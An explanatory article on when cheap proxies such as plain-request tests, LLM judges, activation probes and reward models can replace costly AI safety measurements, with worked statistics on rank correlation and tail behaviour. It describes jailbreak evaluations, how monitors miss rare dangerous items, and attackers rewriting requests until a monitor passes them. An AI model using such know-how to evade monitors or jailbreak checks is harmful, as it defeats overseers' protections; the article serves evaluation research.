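# When cheap correlates may stand in for expensive safety measurements

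## What a cheap stand-in is and how it is usually checked

Many measurements in AI safety research are slow or costly, so researchers often replace them with quicker ones. The quick score is the *cheap measure*, and the measurement it replaces is the *expensive measure*. For example, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested how well open models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into giving help it would normally refuse. For the expensive measure, they attacked the models with six automated methods, which took about half an hour of computing per harmful request. For the cheap measure, they sent each model the same request once, unaltered, and checked whether it complied, which took a second. The two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order. The cheap measure is therefore probably good enough to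 tell which of two models is harder to jailbreak, but it can't show how often a determined attacker would succeed. The correlation alone doesn't reveal that limit.

### Judges, probes and reward models

Much of the substitution in safety work puts a model where a person, or a larger model, used to be.

A *judge* is a language model that scores another model's output in place of a human reader. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes the common pairwise form, in which the judge reads one request and two responses and picks the better response. The researcher then adds up the verdicts into a win rate or a ranking. Safety judges often read a single response and label it harmful or harmless. Researchers use judges partly because they cost less than people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts one human comparison at a dollar or more,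 sometimes above ten, and one from a language model at less than a cent. Judges can also handle more responses than people can. Beyer and colleagues made more than seven million jailbreak attempts, far more than any team could read, so even their expensive measure relied on two cheap classifier models to decide which attempts had succeeded.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest probe multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by a set of learned weights and averages the results into one score. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads the whole exchange and looks for misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost of such a monitor from the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes, each at its own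 price. Rereading the whole conversation at each new message costs more than reading each message once, because the early messages are charged for repeatedly. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that checking all traffic with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, and their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model monitors they compared them with.

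A *reward model* predicts human preferences, and developers use its score to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each response a number, r, so that the predicted probability of people preferring response y to response y′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). A large gap in r means a confident prediction. The training procedure can then use the reward model to score each new output, instead of having human raters judge outputs throughout training. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), language models need thousands to millions of pieces of feedback. At Lambert's prices, a million human comparisons would cost at least a million dollars.

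Substituting a faster test can still be reasonable. Researchers can repeat a one-second test on every intermediate version of a model in training, but they rarely run a test that takes half an hour per prompt, and then only on a few models. The difficulty is knowing what the faster test misses.

### The usual check

Researchers seldom take a substitute on trust, and the check they run has a fairly standard shape:

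1. They draw a *validation sample*, ideally at random from the items that the cheap measure will later have to score.
2. They take both measures on every item in it.
3. They put the items in order by each measure and compute a *rank correlation*, a number from −1 to 1 for how far the two orders match.
4. They report that number and, if it is high, use the cheap measure alone from then on.

For each of 33 models, Beyer and colleagues compared the percentage of 300 harmful requests on which the full set of attacks succeeded with the percentage on which the plain request succeeded. Across model families, the rank correlation between the two was 0.94 by one common formula and 0.83 by another. The sample included only open models with under ten billion parameters, and Beyer and colleagues call for further tests on other sizes and other attacks. The threshold for a "high" correlation is a convention.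 Han and Kim set theirs at 0.8 before they collected their judges' verdicts.

### Three coefficients that record only order

The 0.94 is *Spearman's rho*. To compute it, replace each score by its rank, take the difference d between an item's two ranks, and put the squared differences into

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1)),

where N is the number of items. The formula assumes no ties; with ties, the researcher computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks. The 0.83 is *Kendall's tau*, which works on pairs. A pair of items is concordant if both measures put the same item higher and discordant if they disagree. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant ones, divided by the number of all pairs, N(N − 1)/2. NIST's *Kendalls Tau*, a reference page from the US standards institute, gives several variants that differ only in their treatment of ties.

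Five invented models are enough to work both by hand. Higher percentages mean more danger.

| Model | Full attack succeeds | Plain request succeeds | Rank, full attack | Rank, plain request | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 35% | 1% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 3% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 80% | 2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 95% | 12% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared rank differences sum to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the ten pairs, nine are in the same order and one (C and D) is reversed, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau is easier to interpret because, without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, here 90%.

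When the expensive measure gives a yes or no, such as harmful or harmless, researchers usually report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a model counts as dangerous when the full attack succeeds at least 75% of the time, D and E are positive and A, B and C are negative, which makes six positive-negative pairs. The plain request ranks five of them correctly but puts C above D, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Moving the threshold to 90% or 50% raises the AUROC to 1 without any change in the plain request's scores, because C and D then fall on the same side and their reversal no longer counts.

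AUROC is used to measure how well a detector separates two groups, but it too depends only on order. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil showed in 1982 that it is equivalent to a statistic computed from ranks, a result that *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recounts for clinical tests. If E's 12% in the table were changed to 90%, or the whole column were divided by a hundred, rho, tau and AUROC would not change. A plain request succeeds against model D 2% of the time and the full attack 80% of the time, and none of the three coefficients reflects that gap. Rho and tau also fall by the same amount whether the two most dangerous models are swapped or the two safest, which is one reason the check can miss extreme cases.

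### What one data point stands for

Each row in the table is a whole model, but it could have been a prompt, a single response or a category of failure. The *unit of validation* is what each row represents, and a correlation supports claims only about units of that kind.

Suppose that out of a hundred responses each, model A gives ten harmful ones and model B gives thirty. A cheap measure flags ten of A's responses and thirty of B's, but all the flagged responses are harmless. The measure gets both failure rates and the ranking of the models right, even though it misses every harmful response.

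*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives different formulas for the two levels, using m models and n test samples. Sample-level correlation correlates the two measures across the m outputs for each sample, then averages the results over all n samples. System-level correlation first averages each model's scores on each measure over the samples, then correlates those averages across the models. Averaging the scores first can cancel out disagreements about individual outputs.

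Han and Kim's experiment shows how much the errors in single comparisons can cancel out in a ranking. They gave five judges 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed only weakly with the human votes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is complete agreement), but it ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a rho of 0.967 and a tau of 0.889. GPT-6 Luna did badly on both, with a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17. Averaging removes errors that affect all systems equally, but not a bias towards some of them, and Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did. Some of the weak agreement on single comparisons also comes from the votes themselves, since each comparison has one vote from one user, who may have had unusual taste or been in a hurry.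 Tau is also sensitive to small changes here, because nine systems make only 36 pairs. A fall from 0.889 to 0.667 means that four more pairs are in the wrong order.

This pattern predates language-model judges. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU, a word-overlap score for machine translation, correlated above 0.9 with human ratings of whole systems translating into English but below 0.5 with ratings of single sentences. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that a judge that does well on individual responses does not always rank models well.

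### Five decisions, five demands

What a researcher needs from a cheap measure depends on the decision it will inform. *Ranking models* is the least demanding, because the measure has to put whole models in the right order but its values can be far off. A rank correlation across models directly tests only this decision. A tau of 0.83 means that, ties aside, about one pair of models in twelve is reversed. Whether that matters depends on whether the reversed models were close to begin with, which tau does not measure.

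*Screening* uses the cheap measure to settle the easy items and leaves the rest to the expensive one. A false alarm costs some money because a harmless item gets a second look. A *missed case*, a dangerous item that the cheap measure scores as safe, gets no second look, so the error rate that matters is the share of cleared items that are dangerous. Kramár and colleagues built such a screen for requests to Google's Gemini. They rely on a probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and pass the uncertain requests in between to a language model. With about 8% of requests passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

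*Estimating how often a failure occurs* requires a stand-in that gets the rate itself right, and a correct ranking helps little. In Beyer and colleagues' data, the plain request mostly succeeded less than 5% of the time, except against models that the full attack almost always broke. Reporting the plain request's success rate as the failure rate would badly understate the danger. Errors on single items are tolerable in such an estimate if they balance out, but often they do not. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) compared an automatic score with human ratings of answers to questions and found that the score correctly marked down bad answers but often marked down good ones too.

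A failure rate on a test set is also a poor guide to real-world risk without the *base rate*, which is how common the dangerous case is among all items. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, it produces one harmful answer per 10,000 requests. If one in 100,000 is harmful, it produces one per million. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. They calculate that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once real-world prevalence is included.

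*Raising an alarm* requires a *threshold*, the score above which the system flags or blocks an item. AUROC summarizes performance over every possible threshold, but an alarm uses only one. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set theirs so that a probe flagged at most 5% of harmless traces (records of an AI agent's work) in a deliberately difficult set. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, which are short segments of a trace. Because one percentage counts traces and the other counts chunks, they can't be combined to predict what share of alarms would be real. Suppose instead that an alarm catches 93% of harmful conversations and flags 5% of harmless ones, and that one conversation in a thousand is harmful. In 100,000 conversations, it raises 93 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 55 is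 real. The same alarm would look excellent on a test set that was half harmful. Even a good detector can be a poor trigger for interventions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could lower an agent's success rate.

Using a cheap measure as a *training target*, as developers do with reward models, demands the most of it. In the other four uses, the items being scored stay fixed. Training changes them, because it moves the model towards outputs that score well, including those that do so by mistake. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that benchmark scores, reward signals and safety metrics share this problem, because selection or optimisation can expose a mismatch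 that already existed. A reward model therefore has to agree with people about outputs that did not exist when the researcher drew the validation sample, and training pushes outputs towards the highest scores, where that sample had the fewest items.

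## Why a high rank correlation says little about extreme cases

Rho and tau are calculated from every item in the validation sample, and nearly all the items in a random sample are ordinary. A correlate can therefore have a coefficient close to 1 and still fail on the few items that matter most. This can happen for four reasons, and a bigger random sample removes only one of them.

### A few terrible errors among thousands of good rankings

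Suppose k of N items are dangerous, and the expensive measure ranks all N from 1 (safest) to N (most dangerous). The cheap measure ranks the k dangerous items as the safest, but keeps the correct order within that group and among the remaining items.

A judge would have this kind of blind spot if it treated an opening refusal as a sign of a safe answer. It would then give a very low danger score to a response that begins by refusing but supplies the recipe anyway.

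To find rho, add up the squared rank differences. Each of the k dangerous items falls from the top block to the bottom one, a drop of N − k places. Each of the other N − k items moves up k places to fill the gap. So

Σd² = k(N − k)² + (N − k)k² = k(N − k)N,

and putting this into the formula for rho gives

ρ = 1 − 6k(N − k)/(N² − 1).

Write ε for the misranked fraction, k/N. Unless N is small, the −1 makes no practical difference, and

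ρ ≈ 1 − 6ε(1 − ε).

With ten misranked items in 10,000, ε is 0.001 and rho is 0.994. Tau is also high, because the only reversed pairs are those that match a dangerous item with one of the others. There are k(N − k) such pairs, so tau is about 1 − 4ε(1 − ε), or 0.996.

| Most dangerous items ranked safest, out of 10,000 | Rho | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9994 | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
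| 345 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

A cheap measure could rank the 345 most dangerous items in 10,000 as the safest and still reach Han and Kim's threshold of 0.8.

A rho of 0.994 could come from an unacceptable error, such as ranking the ten worst items as the ten safest, or equally from noise that is harmless for most purposes. If the cheap measure put every item about 316 places (3% of the list) from its proper position, some too high and some too low, the squared differences would add up to nearly the same total as they would with the ten misranked items.

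A high correlation can also hide a less perverse error. If the cheap measure scattered the ten dangerous items at random through the list, rho would be about 0.998.

In a small sample, one large ranking error lowers rho substantially. With 33 items, ranking the most dangerous one as the safest lowers rho to 0.82 even if the rest are in perfect order. Beyer and colleagues' rho of 0.94 therefore rules out that the correlate ranked the easiest model to break as the safest, but the correlate could still fail on a few of the requests behind each model's success rate.

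AUROC also understates errors on extreme cases unless the researcher sets the cutoff between positives and negatives in the right place. If the 1,000 most dangerous items count as positive, and the ten most dangerous score below every negative while the other 990 score above every negative, the AUROC is 0.99. If only those ten count as positive, the AUROC is 0, the worst possible value.

### Samples with nothing dangerous in them

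The calculation so far assumed that the dangerous items were in the validation sample. If they are rare, they usually won't be. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a random item is harmless with probability 0.999, and 200 random items are all harmless with probability

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

So 82% of the time, a researcher who takes both measures on 200 random items learns nothing at all about the dangerous ones.

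The two problems compound when a researcher draws a sample of 200 from the population of 10,000 with ten misranked items. About 82% of such samples contain no dangerous item, and rho is exactly 1. About one in six contain a single dangerous item, at the bottom of the cheap ranking, and rho is 0.97. Fewer than 2% contain two or more, and with two, rho is still 0.94. A researcher who looked only at rho would approve the cheap measure practically every time.

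| Base rate | Chance that 200 random items include no dangerous one | Random items needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | about 300,000 |

The last column gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, which is about three divided by the base rate.

Catching the only dangerous item in a sample is weak evidence, though, because a correlate that misses half of all dangerous items would still catch it half the time. To show with 95% confidence that the correlate misses fewer than one dangerous item in twenty, a researcher needs 59 dangerous items, and the correlate has to catch all of them. A correlate that missed exactly 5% would catch all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, just under 0.05. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, collecting 59 dangerous items by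 random sampling means taking the safety measurement on about 59,000 items. At half an hour of computing per item, the time Beyer and colleagues' attacks took, this would occupy one machine for more than three years. Researchers can reduce the number of measurements by sampling more heavily where they expect dangerous items.

If a sample contains no positive cases, AUROC can't be computed because there are no positive-negative pairs to count, so the researcher can see the problem. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau can still be computed on that sample, and their values look normal.

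A larger random sample solves only the problem of absence. It doesn't reduce dilution, because rho is 0.994 in the population of 10,000, and a sample large enough to include the dangerous items in their true proportion will give about the same value. A larger sample also doesn't help with dangers that don't exist yet, such as a jailbreak that somebody invents after the researcher finishes collecting data.

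### The same correlation with opposite tails

A correlate can also fail by becoming less precise as danger rises, even if it has no blind spot. This can be shown with a *copula*, which describes how two measures are related separately from how each is distributed.

A copula is the joint distribution of two measures after each score is replaced by its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. An item at 0.99 on the cheap measure scores higher than 99% of items on that measure. Each item is then a point in a square whose axes are the two percentiles. Formally, the copula C(u, v) is the share of items with a percentile of at most u on the cheap measure and at most v on the expensive one. The mathematician Abe Sklar introduced the name in 1959, from the Latin for a link or tie, because a copula joins two distributions into a joint one.

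Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau use only the order of the items, so they depend only on the copula, which is the joint distribution of the two measures' percentiles. Each summarizes that whole distribution in one number. At most 1% of items can be above the 99th percentile on both measures, so those items have little effect on either correlation.

Financial risk managers have long faced this problem because a bank needs to know whether its investments will collapse together, which is a separate question from whether they rise and fall together in ordinary weeks. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) uses copulas for this purpose and argues that risk managers need to understand dependence beyond linear correlation.

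*Tail dependence* describes the corner of the square. Take the most dangerous fraction q of items on the cheap measure, and ask what share of them are also in the most dangerous fraction q on the expensive measure. Then let q shrink towards zero:

λ = lim (q → 0) P(expensive percentile > 1 − q | cheap percentile > 1 − q).

If λ is 1, the two measures agree completely on ever more extreme items. If it is 0, the overlap disappears in the limit.

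The *Clayton copula* makes a good test case because its two ends behave so differently. Its formula is

C(u, v) = (u^−θ + v^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ),

where θ sets the strength of the relationship, and tau works out at θ/(θ + 2). With θ = 8, tau is 0.8. On a scatter plot, the points form a narrow band that pinches to a tip at the safe end and frays at the dangerous end. Now turn the plot around, replacing each percentile u by 1 − u and each v by 1 − v. The tip is then at the dangerous end. Two items that were in the same order on both measures before the turn are still in the same order on both after it, so tau is still 0.8. Rho doesn't change either.

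Under the mirrored copula, about 92% of the items in the worst 1% on one measure are also in the worst 1% on the other, because C(0.01, 0.01)/0.01 = 2^(−1/8). Under the original copula, C(0.99, 0.99) is 0.98083, so the share of all items above the 99th percentile on both measures is 1 − 0.99 − 0.99 + 0.98083 = 0.00083, or about 8% of the worst 1%.

The table compares these two cases with a third, the bivariate normal, in which both measures follow bell curves and the points form an elliptical cloud. For the bivariate normal, a tau of 0.8 corresponds to a linear correlation of 0.95.

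| Relationship (tau = 0.8 in each) | Overlap among worst 10% | Among worst 1% | Among worst 0.1% | λ | Share of items to flag to catch 95% of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored Clayton | 92% | 92% | 92% | 0.92 | 1.1% |
| Bivariate normal | 78% | 67% | 59% | 0 | 2.9% |
| Clayton | 51% | 8% | 0.9% | 0 | 29% |

The last column is probably the most useful for screening. To find nearly all of the worst items, a researcher would need to send only 1.1% of items to the expensive measure with the mirrored copula, but 29% with the original, which would lose much of the saving. A validation study that reported only tau would give the same result for both copulas.

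A tau of 0.8 is not evidence that a cheap measure fails on extreme cases, or that it works well there. A researcher who wants to know has to look at the extreme items directly.

A measure with a higher tau can agree less on extreme cases. OpenTURNS's *Tail dependence coefficients*, a page of documentation for a statistics library, illustrates positive tail dependence with the Gumbel copula at θ = 2. This copula has a tau of only 0.5, but its λ is 2 − √2, or 0.59, and about 59% of the cases in the worst 1% on one measure are also in the worst 1% on the other. For the Clayton copula that share is only 8%, yet anyone who chose between substitute measures by tau would prefer it, because its tau is higher.

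The tail dependence λ has limits too, since it is zero for every bivariate normal distribution with a correlation below 1. An item x standard deviations above average on the cheap measure is expected to be only rx standard deviations above average on the expensive one, where r is the linear correlation. The scatter around that expectation has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) regardless of x, while the shortfall (1 − r)x grows with x. When x is large enough, the shortfall is many times the scatter, so an item that reaches x on the cheap measure almost never reaches it on the expensive one.

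However, the overlap can remain large even at very extreme thresholds. With r = 0.95, it is still 43% among the worst one in a million, so a λ of zero doesn't mean that a cheap measure is useless at the thresholds people actually set. For pairs of measures whose λ is zero, OpenTURNS describes a second coefficient that measures how strongly they are related as the threshold becomes more extreme. This coefficient is 0 for the dangerous end of the Clayton copula and 0.95 for the normal copula with r = 0.95. For a particular alarm, the overlap at its own threshold is more informative than either coefficient.

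### Correlations within the flagged items

The fourth reason is that the correlation is normally lower among the items the correlate scores highest than across all items. This matters if a team has time to investigate only some of those high-scoring items and wants to begin with the most dangerous.

Psychologists call this *range restriction* and know it mostly from hiring and admissions. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, the test predicts performance rather poorly among those hired. Jane, in *Direct Selection*, defines range restriction as a sample having less variation than its population. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), on how well the US military's aptitude test predicts performance, plots data for 5,000 simulated people to show how selection changes the scatter.

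Suppose that expected danger rises in a straight line with the cheap score and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. Measure both in standard deviations. The line has slope r, so the cheap score accounts for r² of the variance in danger, and scatter makes up the other 1 − r². Now keep only items above some cheap score. The slope and the scatter don't change, but the cheap scores are closer together. If their standard deviation is now u times what it was, the variance that the cheap score accounts for falls to r²u², and the correlation within the group is

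r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

In a bell curve, the standard deviation among the top 10% is about 0.41 times the overall standard deviation, so u is about 0.41. With r = 0.90, the numerator is 0.37 and the denominator is 0.57, which gives a correlation of about 0.65 in the flagged group. If only the top 1% are flagged, the correlation is about 0.54.

The formula reverses Thorndike's Case II, a correction that recovers the correlation in the full population from the one in the selected group. Le and Schmidt (2006) call Case II by far the most widely used correction for range restriction, and they give its main condition, that people were selected only on the predictor. This condition is met when the cheap measure alone determines which items are flagged. If some items enter the group through human reports, the formula no longer applies without modification.

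The correlation falls in the top 10% because the flagged items differ less in how dangerous they really are. By assumption, the cheap measure's errors are no larger there than anywhere else, but they are larger relative to those differences. The correlation falls even further among the middle 10% of items, from the 45th to the 55th percentile, where 0.90 drops to about 0.15 because bell-curve scores bunch together in the middle. A measure with constant errors would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.65 among flagged items when the overall correlation is 0.90, and researchers can easily misread this as the measure breaking down on dangerous cases. A correlation of 0.2 among flagged items would suggest that it does break down.

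But the lower figure is the right one for deciding which flagged item to look at first. A team that relied on the 0.90 would trust the order of its queue too much.

A sample can also vary more than the population, which Jane calls range enhancement. A researcher who tests a cheap measure on plainly harmless and plainly dangerous items, and leaves out the unclear ones, will overstate the correlation. If the sample includes only the top and bottom 10% by cheap score, a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.72. Many safety test sets are split this way, with half the requests harmful and half innocuous.

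### Why the tails come apart, and when they stay together

Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart*, the best-known informal account of extreme cases, begins with familiar examples. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest people aren't the best players. The fastest servers in tennis are very good players but not the best of their time, and the richest people tend to be clever but not the cleverest.

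One could explain each case by a hidden cost, such as very tall players being less agile. Lewis thinks such costs are common but doubts that every example has one, and offers a general explanation. A scatter plot of two correlated quantities usually looks roughly like a tilted ellipse. The ellipse's rightmost point is not its highest point, so the item with the largest value on one axis generally doesn't have the largest value on the other. For a normal distribution in standard units, the height at the rightmost point is the correlation r times the maximum height.

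Lewis also gives a toy model that explains the ellipse. In it, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are three above. The ten will probably be near average in conscientiousness, because a group that small seldom includes anyone extreme. Among the 500, somebody is likely to be two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. That person's total is 3 + 2 = 5, against about 4 for a typical member of the ten. The wealthiest person is therefore likely to come from the larger group, even though the ten are richer on average.

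The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose a response's danger depends partly on something a cheap measure detects, such as explicit wording, and partly on something it misses, such as whether the instructions would work. The most explicit response probably isn't the most dangerous, because many more responses are slightly less explicit, and some of those will contain instructions that work very well.

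Lewis's geometric argument is shorter. Subtract the average from each measure, and treat its scores on N items as the coordinates of an arrow in N-dimensional space. The correlation between two measures is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. To predict one from the other, go the given distance along the first arrow and read off how far that reaches along the second, which means multiplying by the cosine. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so an item at +4 standard deviations on one measure, about 1 in 30,000, is expected to be at only +2 on the other, about 1 in 40. The gap grows in proportion to the distance travelled. (Lewis calls the 0.5 an R-square, but the calculation is for r itself. A correlation of 0.5 explains a quarter of the variance, not half.)

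For any fixed correlation below 1, the chance that the same item comes top on both measures falls towards zero as the number of items grows. Lewis notes that a tighter correlation needs a larger sample before this effect shows. In Gwern's simulations of normal variables, reported in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an even chance of the same item coming top on both requires a correlation of about 0.78 with ten items and 0.91 with a hundred. The chance can still grow relative to guessing. With a correlation of 0.25, Gwern's simulated chance is 58% for two items, where guessing would give 50%, and 11% for twenty items, where guessing would give 5%.

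This result concerns only whether the same item is the most extreme on both measures, which a safety team seldom needs to know. The team needs dangerous items to score high enough on the cheap measure to get attention. In the normal model with r = 0.9, an item at +4 standard deviations of danger has an expected cheap score of +3.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Even if it doesn't have the highest cheap score, it lands in the top 1% more than 99% of the time. With r = 0.5, the same item reaches the top 1% only about a third of the time, so a team that reviews only the top 1% would miss most such items. Lewis similarly concludes that the charity that looks best is probably not the very best, but is still the best bet.

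The 2026 reply to this argument is that extreme values of two measures sometimes do occur together. Its first example is people who reach the top of several fields. If about 100,000 of the world's eight billion people belong to the elite of some field, and success in one field were unrelated to success in another, about one person would belong to two elites. Dozens are easy to list. The list is rough evidence, since it includes people from several centuries and whoever compiles it decides what counts as a field, but the explanation is sound. One extreme outcome can make another more likely, as when Arnold Schwarzenegger's bodybuilding titles led to film roles and his film fame helped him become governor of California. A strong common cause can also make extremes occur together, as in the financial crisis of 2008, when investments that had seemed unrelated fell at the same time.

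A simple model shows when each outcome occurs. Let the cheap score be S + A and the expensive score be S + B, where S is what the two measures share, and A and B are independent of S and of each other. If all three have the same variance, the linear correlation is 0.5 whatever their distributions. The outcome then depends on which parts are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large values become rare only slowly, as a power of their size. When a sum includes heavy-tailed parts, an extreme total nearly always comes from one enormous part rather than several fairly large ones.

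| Heavy-tailed parts (the rest are normal) | Tail dependence λ | What produces an extreme cheap score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | S and A both fairly large |
| S only | 1 | An enormous S, which raises both scores |
| A and B only | 0 | An enormous A, which leaves the expensive score ordinary |
| All three, equally | 1/2 | S or A, equally often |

The first row is the case in Lewis's ellipse, and the second is the case described in the reply. The third row shows that heavy tails make the extremes on the two measures coincide only when they are in the part that the measures share. The third row is also worse than the first, because a very high score on the cheap measure still indicates above-average danger when errors are normal, but the highest scores may indicate nothing when errors are heavy-tailed. This is a particular hazard when developers train a model to produce high scores.

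Safety measures could plausibly fall under any of these rows. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began giving malicious advice in reply to unrelated questions. A single change had increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and in such cases even a crude test for one kind could help detect the others. The reverse happens when an attacker rewrites a harmful request until a monitor scores it as harmless. The monitor's error is then largest on the requests where the attacker tried hardest, which may well be the most dangerous ones.

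## Ranking models by jailbreak resistance with quick tests

Extreme cases matter less when ranking whole models, because a model's failure rate is an average over many requests and one badly misjudged request hardly changes it. Beyer and colleagues' comparison of 33 open models is the clearest case for replacing a slow safety test with a quick one.

### Five minutes against six days

Of the six automated attacks that Beyer and colleagues combined, some search for text that weakens a model's refusals, one uses templates written by people, and another has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. Together they produced 727 prompts for each of the 300 harmful requests, and a request counted as broken if any of the 727 worked. Testing each request took 1,731 seconds on an H100 data-centre GPU, or about six days per model.

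The three quick measures all test the model itself, unlike scores that measure harmful intent in a prompt. The direct test sends the request unaltered. Prefilling sends the same request but starts the model's reply with words of agreement. The third method alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so it requires access to the model's weights. The first two take a second per request and the third takes about five, so the direct test takes five minutes for all 300 requests.

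The direct test was the weakest attack but gave the best ranking. Across model families, it had a rho of 0.94 and a tau of 0.83, compared with 0.79 and 0.61 for prefilling and 0.90 and 0.73 for the third method. The abstract of Beyer and colleagues' workshop version gives 0.97 for the best rho. The direct test's linear fit was poor because it rarely succeeded against most models. Among versions of Llama 3 8B, the linear correlation was only 0.62.

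Two features of the sample probably make the result look stronger than it is. Many of the models are close relatives, such as retrained versions of Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, so they provide less independent evidence than 33 unrelated models would. The sample also ranges from models that jailbreaks nearly always defeat to models with specialised defences, which makes ranking easier.

The most convincing use of quick tests is choosing among checkpoints, the intermediate versions a developer saves during training. Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for between 1 and 300 steps to resist jailbreaks, and the success rates of the direct test and the full attack generally rose and fell together. A second training method gave a similar result, but with only four checkpoints. A developer could run the direct test on every checkpoint and the full attack on the best two or three. If the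 direct test misorders two similar checkpoints, the developer loses little.

### How a test that rarely succeeds can rank models

A simple example shows why the direct test can rank models correctly. Suppose a language model's resistance to harmful requests follows a bell curve across requests, and the model complies when its resistance is below zero. Average resistance is 2 standard deviations above zero in model A and 2.5 in model B, so the plain request succeeds 2.3% of the time against A and 0.6% against B. If the full attack lowers resistance by 2 standard deviations on every request, it succeeds 50% of the time against A and 31% against B. The order is the same, but the direct test results alone did not indicate that the attack would succeed on half of the requests against A.

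Ranking models with a direct test depends on the full attack lowering resistance by about the same amount in every model. Training a model to recognise plainly worded harmful requests may reduce their success rate without making the full attack, which rewrites them, any less effective. So it is much safer to use the direct test to compare finished checkpoints than to train against it.

The test also needs enough requests to produce some successes. With 50 requests, A and B would both score zero nearly a quarter of the time, leaving the researcher unable to tell them apart. With 300, A would produce about seven successes and B about two, and they would almost never both score zero. Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where the method that alters the prompt's internal numbers ranked models better with fewer than 50 requests and the direct test ranked them better with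 50 or more. They expect the number required to grow as models become more robust.

A score of zero is weak evidence of safety even with 300 requests. If a model complies with 1% of plain harmful requests, the chance that 300 random ones all fail is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

By the general rule for bounding unseen failures, a model that scores zero could therefore still have a true rate near 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the model would give 10,000 harmful answers to a million harmful requests without any jailbreak. In the bell-curve model above, a direct rate of 1% corresponds to a full-attack rate of 37%.

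Beyer and colleagues also recorded only one answer per request, with the model choosing the most probable word at each step. Deployed chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed when a user sends it again.

### When the safest models all score zero

If several models score zero, the direct test can't say which of them is safest, and the rank correlation barely registers the problem. Suppose the k safest of N models tie at zero and the cheap measure ranks all the others perfectly. With the tied models sharing their average rank, rho is

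ρ = √(1 − (k³ − k)/(N³ − N)).

If a quick test gave the 16 safest of 33 models the same score and ranked the rest correctly, its rho would be 0.94. It could therefore match Beyer and colleagues' rho without distinguishing among those 16 models. Tau-b, which adjusts for ties, would be 0.88.

Direct requests often have low success rates on newer models too. In *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests with text and other media, plain text requests succeeded 3.1% of the time on average, while iterative attacks succeeded far more often by the same standard.

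More expensive tests can also leave models tied. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random and 500 assembled by an experienced attacker. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests without jailbreaks would hardly have separated the four models, because every model refused almost all of the plain chemistry and explosives requests.

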